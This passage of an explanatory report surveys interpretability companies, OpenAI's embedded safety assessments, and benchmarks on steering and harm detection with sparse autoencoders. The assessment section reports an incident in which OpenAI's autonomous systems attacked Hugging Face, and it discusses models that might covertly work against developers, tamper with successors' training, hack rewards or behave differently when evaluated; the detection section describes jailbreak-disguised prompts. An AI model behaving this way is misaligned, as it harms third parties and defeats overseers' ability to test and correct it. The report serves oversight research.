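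Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, from February 2026, announces a $150 million round led by B Capital at a valuation of $1.25 billion, six times the company's valuation ten months earlier. The named investors include Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic isn't among them, although the list ends with "and others".

In the announcement, Goodfire describes a "model design environment", a platform for "intentional design" and scientific discovery. Intentional design means using knowledge of a model's internals to train, debug and monitor it. Scientific discovery means extracting what a specialised model has learned about a field such as biology. Goodfire names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. It doesn't mention Ember or sparse autoencoders.

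In the same month, Goodfire added a notice to its Llama 3 post stating that the SAE demo and API "have been deprecated". The notice gives no reason. One reason may be that a dictionary works only for the model whose activations it was trained on. By then both of Ember's language models were more than a year old, and replacing either would have required a new dictionary with new labels. The companies with the most to spend were also training their own models, which an API for Llama couldn't help them with.

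### Silico

Goodfire's current product is Silico, which began as an internal tool. It combines a workspace for training and debugging models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. For example, a team might ask why its model does badly on one kind of input, and the agent could look for the cause in the model's internals. The research firm Verdantix lists life sciences, robotics and language models as the main areas of use. Individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can install an enterprise version on their own machines.

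Goodfire charges $1,000 a month per enterprise user, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam. It also sells research engagements, in which its engineers work directly with a customer, and these can easily cost more than a million dollars. The company plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

It is unclear how much of Silico still depends on dictionaries. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, offers to "decompose your model into interpretable features" but doesn't name the method. "Features" could mean the learned units of a sparse autoencoder or something else. Goodfire hadn't abandoned dictionaries when it retired the API, since it described training one on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking that same month.

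But much of Goodfire's newer research uses other methods. In June 2026 it published work on detecting evaluation awareness from logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Balsam's interview covers the curved shapes in which models arrange some concepts, and a way to predict what a dataset will teach a model before training. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues that researchers should go back to neurons. Dictionaries are probably now one of several tools in Silico. A customer would have to ask whether a particular finding came from a dictionary, a probe or a neuron.

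### Other firms and non-profits

Goodfire had competitors from the start. Tilde, also founded in 2024, released Sieve, a complete set of tools for controlling a model through sparse autoencoders, a week before Goodfire released Ember. Tilde had raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures, but by August 2025 it was focusing on infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train, according to Contrary Research.

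Two smaller firms in the same profile chose narrower markets. Reticular applies Matryoshka autoencoders to protein models. Wisent, which had raised between £250,000 and £500,000, in effect sells one of the baselines that dictionaries have to beat. Instead of training a dictionary, it compares a model's activations on small sets of contrasting examples and builds filters from the differences. Customers can start using the filters within minutes.

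The most widely useful service is Neuronpedia, a free website created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It hosts dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire and many independent researchers. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, see the text that activates each one, try new text, and steer a model in the browser. Its listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

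Its front page also shows the field moving to other methods. The newest entries are for natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, a linear map that translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they tend to lead to. But people are still adding dictionaries, including some for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, including deception, risks to children and agents that act against instructions. It makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. Its mission is public oversight, and much of what it offers is evidence about models that others have built.

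### Open dictionaries, papers, posts and customer stories

How much outsiders can check varies widely, even within one company's work. Goodfire's open dictionaries are the easiest to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download the one for Llama 3.3 70B, run it on new text and measure how well it rebuilds the model's activations. Testing a label takes only a browser and Neuronpedia. If a feature labelled "sarcasm" is equally active on sincere compliments, the label is wrong, even if it scored well in Goodfire's own tests.

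The open dictionaries cover the same two Llama models as Ember, so researchers can still repeat experiments that read or adjust features despite the end of the API. However, researchers may have to rebuild functions such as AutoSteer themselves.

Papers that describe their methods and share their code come next in how much outsiders can check, but only if the model is open too. Gao and colleagues released a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, which outsiders can study in detail. They can't do this with the paper's most striking result, a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, because OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights. Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights either. In both cases, readers can judge the reasoning and try the method on another model, but they have to trust the company about the result itself.

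Company posts vary more, and some openly describe what doesn't work. In a post on its dictionary for a larger Llama model, Goodfire calls the evaluation of steering "tricky" and "largely qualitative". It had used a language model to grade the results at scale, but concluded that people still needed to look at the outputs.

Marketing pages leave out most of what a reader would need to check their claims. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, reports an approach that cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge. It also reports about 30% more viable candidate materials from a model that got feedback from its own internals. The company's funding announcement reports that training with interpretability tools cut a language model's hallucinations by half. Any of these claims may be right, but checking them would require knowing the model,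 the test set, how the researchers counted successes, and how hard they tried to make the simpler method work.

Customer stories are the weakest evidence. Contrary Research writes that Ember's early users reported higher scores on safety benchmarks, faster audits for personal data and new scientific insights, but gives no figures. In August 2025 it also reported that Ember's traffic was nearly tripling every month, but six months later the API was no longer available. Usage can grow quickly even if a product doesn't work well enough to keep, or if customers use it mainly out of curiosity.

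Contrary Research calls Goodfire's Ember the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, but Neuronpedia dates its own interpretability API to March 2024, nine months earlier. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the one independent audit the company advertises found no exceptions. A SOC 2 audit examines how a company protects its customers' data, not whether its research is correct.

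### Why some assessors want to work inside the labs

None of these public materials lets an outsider look inside the strongest models, because their developers keep the weights private. Outside testers have usually had access to a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late.

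Its main example is an incident earlier in the year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks also come from models that a company uses internally before release, which might, for example, tamper with the training of their successors. How dangerous a model is also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Someone who has only the model can't check those procedures.

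Evaluation awareness also makes tests of a finished model less reliable. An assessor with access to activations can look for signs of it that don't appear in the model's output. One with access to earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can try to find out when it began.

These are good arguments for inside access, and no amount of work on open models would replace it. Anthropic was the first to promise such access to independent evaluators. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

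### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are. Depending on their task, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, and talk to some of the researchers responsible.

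Apollo Research asks the broadest question, whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

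METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Starting in early December, Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting the grading to score well instead of doing what was wanted).

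OpenAI says Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse model internals, aiming to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's internal researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work continues.

If Goodfire found that a training run was teaching a model to hide its mistakes, under this arrangement it would tell OpenAI's researchers, who could change the run. That would be valuable, perhaps more so than a critical report months later. But the public wouldn't learn whether OpenAI's models are safe, which is what an independent assessment is usually meant to tell them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for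 OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They discussed a price more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If so, he was drawn to an argument for reading neurons directly, rather than to the dictionaries Goodfire had started with. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

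### What the assessors may publish

The terms are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in unusual detail and states that the access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

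The most serious restriction is that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. This removes much of the public benefit of inside access, since Apollo's case for such access relies heavily on the risks of models that the public never sees. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them.

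Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team turned off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

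Critics object most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This is likely to deter employees who have noticed a problem and don't want a manager to know they raised it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell assessors what the assessments are missing.

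OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and thinks all four choices are good. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment and hopes it will lead to something closer.

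The right to describe the restrictions publicly is the best feature of these agreements. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce found nothing or was unable to look, which they usually can't tell from an ordinary company post.

### Who pays, and who has an interest

Transluce has done the most to separate itself from the company it assesses. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's protocol for the programme also has provisions on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods.

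Goodfire has the most complicated position of the four. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has invested in it, and OpenAI has discussed buying it. Goodfire will also analyse OpenAI's models with the platform it sells to other customers, so a success there would be excellent advertising. With Anthropic as an investor, Goodfire might gain from finding faults at OpenAI, but it might prefer to report them quietly if it hopes for more work from OpenAI.

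The assessors also have ties to one another, which are hard to avoid entirely because few people have the skills for this work. Apollo was one of Ember's first users and has worked with OpenAI on earlier studies, and Anthropic funds both Goodfire and Neuronpedia. These ties would matter less if Goodfire published enough detail for people with no stake in the outcome to repeat its analysis on an open model.

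## How well do features steer a model?

Turning up a feature can change what a model writes without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Whether this is a good way to control a model depends on how it compares with a better prompt or finetuning (further training on examples), and on what else it changes.

### What the intervention changes

An activation x is the sum of the rebuilt part, x̂, and the error term, ε, which steering leaves alone. The decoder only multiplies directions and adds them up, so changing one feature's activation from h to h̃ gives

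x̃ = x + (h̃ − h) d

where d is the feature's direction.

In the earlier "red triangle" example, the third feature had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 1.5, which rebuilt x = (0.9, 1.2) exactly. Raising that activation to 3 adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2), so x moves to (1.8, 2.4). If the model's activation had been (1.0, 1.2) and the feature had still been at 1.5, ε would have been (0.1, 0) and the result (1.9, 2.4). Steering can also have side effects. The model stores "red" and "triangle" separately, so someone who used this feature to get only more red would have doubled both.

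Some researchers "clamp" the feature, fixing it at the same value on every token. Others add the same amount to its value on every token. If the feature is already at 3 on some token, clamping it to 3 changes nothing there, while adding 1.5 raises it to 4.5.

In the formula, the dictionary matters mainly because it supplies the direction d. It is worth the effort for steering only if its directions are better or easier to find than those from simpler sources.

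### Choosing a feature by attribution

The attribution method behind Goodfire's chat window estimates how much each feature affects L, the chosen token's score minus the average score. It uses backpropagation, the method that computes gradients during training, to get g, a list of how much L would change for a small change in each entry of x. It then multiplies g and d entry by entry and adds the products to estimate one feature's effect.

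If g is (2, −1) and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so raising the feature by 1.5 should raise L by about 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. One backward pass gives this number for every feature at every token.

Goodfire used raw scores rather than probabilities because a token's probability can also rise when the scores of other tokens fall, which made the results confusing. Adding up a feature's effects over all tokens reliably found good candidates, while taking only the largest effect did not. The estimate holds for small changes, but users often make large ones. It also finds features that influenced the model's reply, which may not be the ones needed for a very different reply.

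### Golden Gate Claude and the bias test

Feature steering became widely known in May 2024, when Anthropic let the public talk for a day to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up very high. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that a single feature could have a strong and recognisable effect, but the model also brought up the bridge when it was irrelevant.

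Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering on the same model. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on Claude's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

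Within the usable range, some features did what their labels suggested. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The label came from text that discusses gender bias, which isn't enough to tell whether turning up the feature makes the model more or less biased.

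The most encouraging result came from steering with the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature. At a strength of 5, this reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test, but overall bias fell by only about 3%. In a small additional experiment, prompts had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. Anthropic applied steering to the user's question as well as the model's reply, which may have made the results less precise.

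### Why similar features behave differently

Goodfire saw uneven effects among similar-looking Llama 3 features, possibly because an edit at layer 19 misses whatever later layers add.

Goodfire also found that promoting a behaviour was easier than suppressing it. Its dictionary often contained "echo" features, which are active on similar text. The L1 penalty allows them because two features with an activation of ½ incur the same penalty as one with an activation of 1. Turning up one echo was usually enough to promote a behaviour, but suppressing it often required setting several echoes to negative values. Goodfire suggests that the cause is self-repair, in which the rest of the model restores a removed signal but may amplify an added one. A simpler reason may be that if two echoes each carry half of a concept, removing one leaves the other half in place.

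Goodfire reported no test of either explanation. Researchers could test the first by building dictionaries at several layers and adjusting matching features together, and the second by removing a feature and measuring whether later layers write its direction back into the residual stream. Goodfire also guesses that features become readable before they become good for steering, perhaps because the encoder learns faster than the decoder.

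Later work suggests that a feature's depth in the model matters too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures how far researchers have to turn up a feature before the output responds. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 produced no response at any strength tried. At layer 36, 46% produced none, even though the researchers had already discarded features with almost no effect on the output.

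### Features against prompts and finetuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared features with other ways of steering on a large scale. They took lists of 500 concepts from the feature labels in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. They steered the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models at two layers each. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in the concept. For example, it might have to explain how to boil an egg and mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

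A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. A reply with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A reply only about bridges scores 0 because it doesn't follow the instruction.

Each concept came with ten instructions. The researchers used five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to measure the result. They also generated 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, for the methods that needed them. The simplest of these methods steers with the difference between the average activations on the two halves.

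| Method | How it works | Average score | 9B model, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning learns small edits to the activations | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | Finetuning learns small additions to the weights | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction that both detects and steers | 0.543 | 0.630 |
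| Difference of means | Subtraction of two average activations | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | The feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 | 0.191 |

The team tried full finetuning only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts, where it scored 0.676. If ties count as half a win, prompts beat features on 94.5% of concepts, and the difference of means beat features on 58.7%. The difference of means was also far behind prompts.

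Prompts scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and more than 1 on the larger one, while features scored no higher on the larger model than on the smaller one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but newer models follow instructions much better than Gemma 2 does, so the gap between prompts and features has probably grown.

The comparison favours prompts because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It may also understate what features can do, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. They therefore also used their examples to pick the feature that best separated text with the concept from text without it. These features scored slightly lower, at 0.157, so a feature can be good at detecting a concept but poor at making the model produce it.

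### Choosing features by their effect on output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose choosing features by their effect on the output. They distinguish input features, which mainly track patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. When they strongly turned up an input feature in Gemma 2 that was active on the word "primary", the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from that word. Setting an output feature for hair to the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

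To tell them apart, the researchers first run the feature's direction through the step that normally turns the model's final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. They then turn the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest. For this token they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is its rank, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p its probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because V is very large, P is close to the token's probability whenever the token ranks near the top. The test needs no examples and, with a neutral prompt, only one run of the model per feature.

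On AxBench's concepts, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues conclude that features become competitive with supervised methods such as LoRA, but this comparison is too generous to features. The filter removes concepts along with their features, so 0.546 is an average over concepts that are easier to steer, while LoRA's 0.602 covers all 500. The higher average doesn't help a customer who needs one of the removed concepts.

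Their scores were also well above AxBench's before any filtering. They used different instructions and a different judge. They averaged each grade over several replies before taking the harmonic mean, which is more lenient than scoring each reply separately. For example, if one reply gets 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 2 for relevance, each reply scores 0 on its own. Averaging first gives grades of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

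Better labels may matter more than output scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though still below a prompt. Adding the output score to their selection helped only modestly. These results cover only the best-matched features, and a customer may need a concept that no feature matches well.

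Another approach is to use many features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts with the features whose activity differs most between examples of wanted and unwanted output, then adds features with similar directions. This helps recover concepts that the dictionary has split into several features. On Llama 2 7B, the best version of the method produced the desired sentiment 67% of the time, compared with 45% for difference-of-means steering and 38% without steering. On Gemma 2 2B, it did so 51% of the time, compared with 42% for difference-of-means steering, and it had no advantage on one of the other two tasks.

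This is the best evidence that a dictionary can supply better directions than a simple average. But the method needs labelled examples, as the average does, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with prompting.

### What else steering changes

AxBench scores only fluency and relevance, so a steered reply can score well and still be wrong. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could still answer MMLU questions when steered with Goodfire's AutoSteer. Given a description such as "be funny", AutoSteer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature. The researchers tried 14 descriptions on 171 questions and compared AutoSteer with putting the description in the prompt.

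On Llama 3.1 8B, AutoSteer produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, with an average grade of 3.34 compared with 2.98, but its accuracy was only 46%, compared with 66% for the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy was 73% with AutoSteer and 87% with the prompt. The effect on accuracy varied by behaviour. The smaller model answered only 32% of questions correctly when AutoSteer was set to humour, but 61% when it was set to conciseness. Some of the errors were formatting errors, since a reply without a valid answer tag counted as wrong. The comparison also used the steering strengths that AutoSteer chose, and weaker ones might have reduced accuracy less.

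Steering for safety involves the same trade-off. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in those benchmarks, so refusals did not cause the lower scores.

The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models. It measured eleven side effects, including changes in mathematical ability, social bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training). No activation steering method produced more of the concept than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects on average. This held for over 99% of a million random weightings of the side effects, or about 90%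 when a few side effects were allowed to dominate.

On English instructions with the 9B model, the prompt raised the AxBench-style score by 1.03, LoRA by 0.69, the difference of means by 0.35 and a single feature by 0.08. Yang and colleagues didn't choose features by their effect on the output, so a user who did could probably do better than 0.08. One steering method, A-PSR, raised the score by 1.18, more than the prompt did. It learns from examples to imitate a prompt's effect at every layer. Its side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range. When the instructions were in other languages, most methods still produced the concept, but the replies tended to follow the instruction less closely.

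The damage varies a lot between methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering methods that don't use a dictionary on Llama 3.3 70B. One kept MMLU accuracy within about 3 points of normal. Another, steering towards honesty, lowered it by 16 points because it also intervened on text that needed no correction.

Side effects are also partly predictable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three open models. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though steering towards the second weakened the first. The researchers could forecast many of these effects before steering. Such forecasts could help developers decide which tests to run first.

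### When to choose steering

Most customers who want to change how a model writes should start with a prompt. Prompting costs almost nothing, works on models whose weights are private, and does less damage than steering. Finetuning makes sense if prompts aren't reliable enough and the customer has good examples of a behaviour the model should always show.

Steering is most useful when a customer needs precise control over the strength of a behaviour. The customer can prompt a model for a slightly warmer tone, but with steering they can raise the strength by 10% and change it again for the next reply. This requires access to the model's activations, which Goodfire no longer sells through its API, so the customer would probably have to run an open model. Even then, if they have labelled examples, a difference of means or a learned direction is worth trying before training a dictionary. Neurons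 are another source of directions that requires little compute.

A ready-made dictionary makes more sense when there are no examples, or when the aim is to understand the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" that is less useful in production, but they value it in research as a test of whether a feature's label is right. Researchers can also use steering to answer other questions. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment described earlier, for example, showed that the model had the knowledge to answer.

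## Do features detect harmful behaviour better than simple probes?

Detection is easier for a feature than steering, because the feature only has to be active when something harmful is happening, without having to change what the model writes. The AxBench results suggest that some features can do this even though they steer badly. But the baseline is also stronger for detection, because a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect.

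### Why a few features might generalise better

Researchers hoped that features would outperform simple probes on unfamiliar text, though few expected an advantage on text similar to the training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

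They argue that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data. The first is noise, which is specific to the training examples and becomes harmless with enough data. The second is spurious correlation, as when all the deceptive examples happen to be emails. This is more dangerous because it holds throughout the dataset but not outside it. The third is patterns that go with harm everywhere, and a good probe relies on these.

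A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the residual stream, so it can combine many weak cues, including spurious ones. A classifier limited to five features has much less freedom to do this. The hypothesis was that if those features stood for concepts such as violence or fraud, the classifier would pick up the ones that matter and ignore incidental formatting.

### DeepMind's test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

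The task was to decide whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. A harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak disguised it and the model complied. A prompt counted as harmless if it quoted the same request but only asked how many words the request contained. A detector therefore couldn't succeed by looking for alarming words or by predicting whether the model would refuse.

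Smith and colleagues built a training set of 4,046 examples, taking harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and used two kinds of harmless rewriting, such as the word-counting request. The out-of-distribution test set had 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two new jailbreaks, two new harmless rewritings, and prompts that sound toxic but aren't.

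The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. This surprised the team almost as much as the failure of the features.

The best single feature couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers with between 5 and 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, the reverse of the hypothesized result. The team suspected that its dictionary was at fault because Gemma Scope's training data contained no replies written by the chat model. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

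Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on x̂, the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation. This probe can use every feature at once, so its only disadvantage is the information the dictionary leaves out. On familiar test prompts it scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations, but out of distribution it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a dictionary finetuned on chat. Evidently, some of the information that helps to recognise harm under a new jailbreak was in ε, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

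Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and guess that more than one is right. The dictionary may lack some relevant directions or have learned the relevant concepts badly. Its features for spurious patterns may also be as good as its features for real ones, in which case using few features gives no protection against the spurious ones. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends on what the people labelling the data count as harmful. If that were the whole explanation, though, it would be odd that a single direction found by a linear probe works so well on new jailbreaks.

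The dictionary helped the team clean the training data before comparing the detectors. One of the features that best separated the two training datasets was active on question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team then removed the formatting differences it had found. Both kinds of detector benefited from the cleaner data, so the linear probe's score partly reflects the dictionary's help. Someone building a linear probe without a dictionary might have missed the problem, although there are other ways to find it.

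### Was it a fair test of dictionaries?

The post concluded that sparse autoencoders are "unlikely to be a magic bullet", and the team gave research on them a lower priority as part of a wider change of strategy at DeepMind. Neel Nanda told Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that the experiment was one of several reasons for the decision. Attempts to use features for other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, had also failed, and researchers had found faults such as composition and absorption. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, and Nanda thought good uses for a really powerful tool should be easier to find.

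Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test dictionaries in the way the team supposed. Even a perfect dictionary, with a clean feature for every concept in the model, might not give better detectors if each detector can use only a few features. If harmful intent depended a little on each of 50 concepts, a classifier with five perfect features would miss most of the evidence, while a linear probe would not. On this view, the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and found that they don't.

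This is a good objection to one reading of the result, and Smith and colleagues had already conceded that they were no longer sure even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe. But the objection doesn't help anyone planning to build a detector out of features. Nanda would have accepted features that performed nearly as well as the linear probe, but he thought such a large gap suggested that the dictionary hadn't found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

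Marks would prefer tests in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features the detector may use. The person can rule out a feature labelled "question marks", for example, without collecting new data. These tests use the labels, which are the one thing a dictionary has that a linear probe lacks. The largest comparison of features and probes so far includes a small experiment of this kind.

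### 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, reports that comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball, and whether a sentence is grammatical. Few of the tasks concern harm, but testing on so many reduces the risk of happening to pick only tasks that suit features.

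The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and replicated the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they compared each feature's average activation on "yes" and "no" examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and trained a simple classifier on those. They tested this against five standard methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network.

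A developer has to choose a method using the data available, without knowing which will do best on new data. A count of each method's wins doesn't reflect this choice, so Kantamneni and colleagues imitated it in a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the method with the highest score on a validation set, which is data held back from training for this purpose, and recorded its score on a separate test set. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with feature-based classifiers added.

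Adding a feature-based classifier to the methods a developer can choose from can lower the test score. Suppose that logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation set and the feature-based classifier scores 0.91, so the developer picks the classifier that uses features. If logistic regression would have scored 0.90 on the test set but the feature-based classifier scores only 0.88, the extra option has lowered the test score by 0.02. With plenty of balanced data, choosing by validation score selected features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

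Features might still help when data are poor, because a probe with thousands of weights then has the most room to go wrong. The researchers tried three such conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the total.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.

Wrong labels also corrupt the validation set, so for the noisy condition the researchers stopped using validation scores to choose a method and compared logistic regression directly with a classifier of 128 features. Adding features brought no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, and the 128-feature classifier did no better than logistic regression at any level of label noise. In the scarcity and imbalance tests, the selection procedure chose features for as many as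 40 datasets, so they had ample opportunity to improve the results. Features performed well on the validation set about as often as they fell short on the test set.

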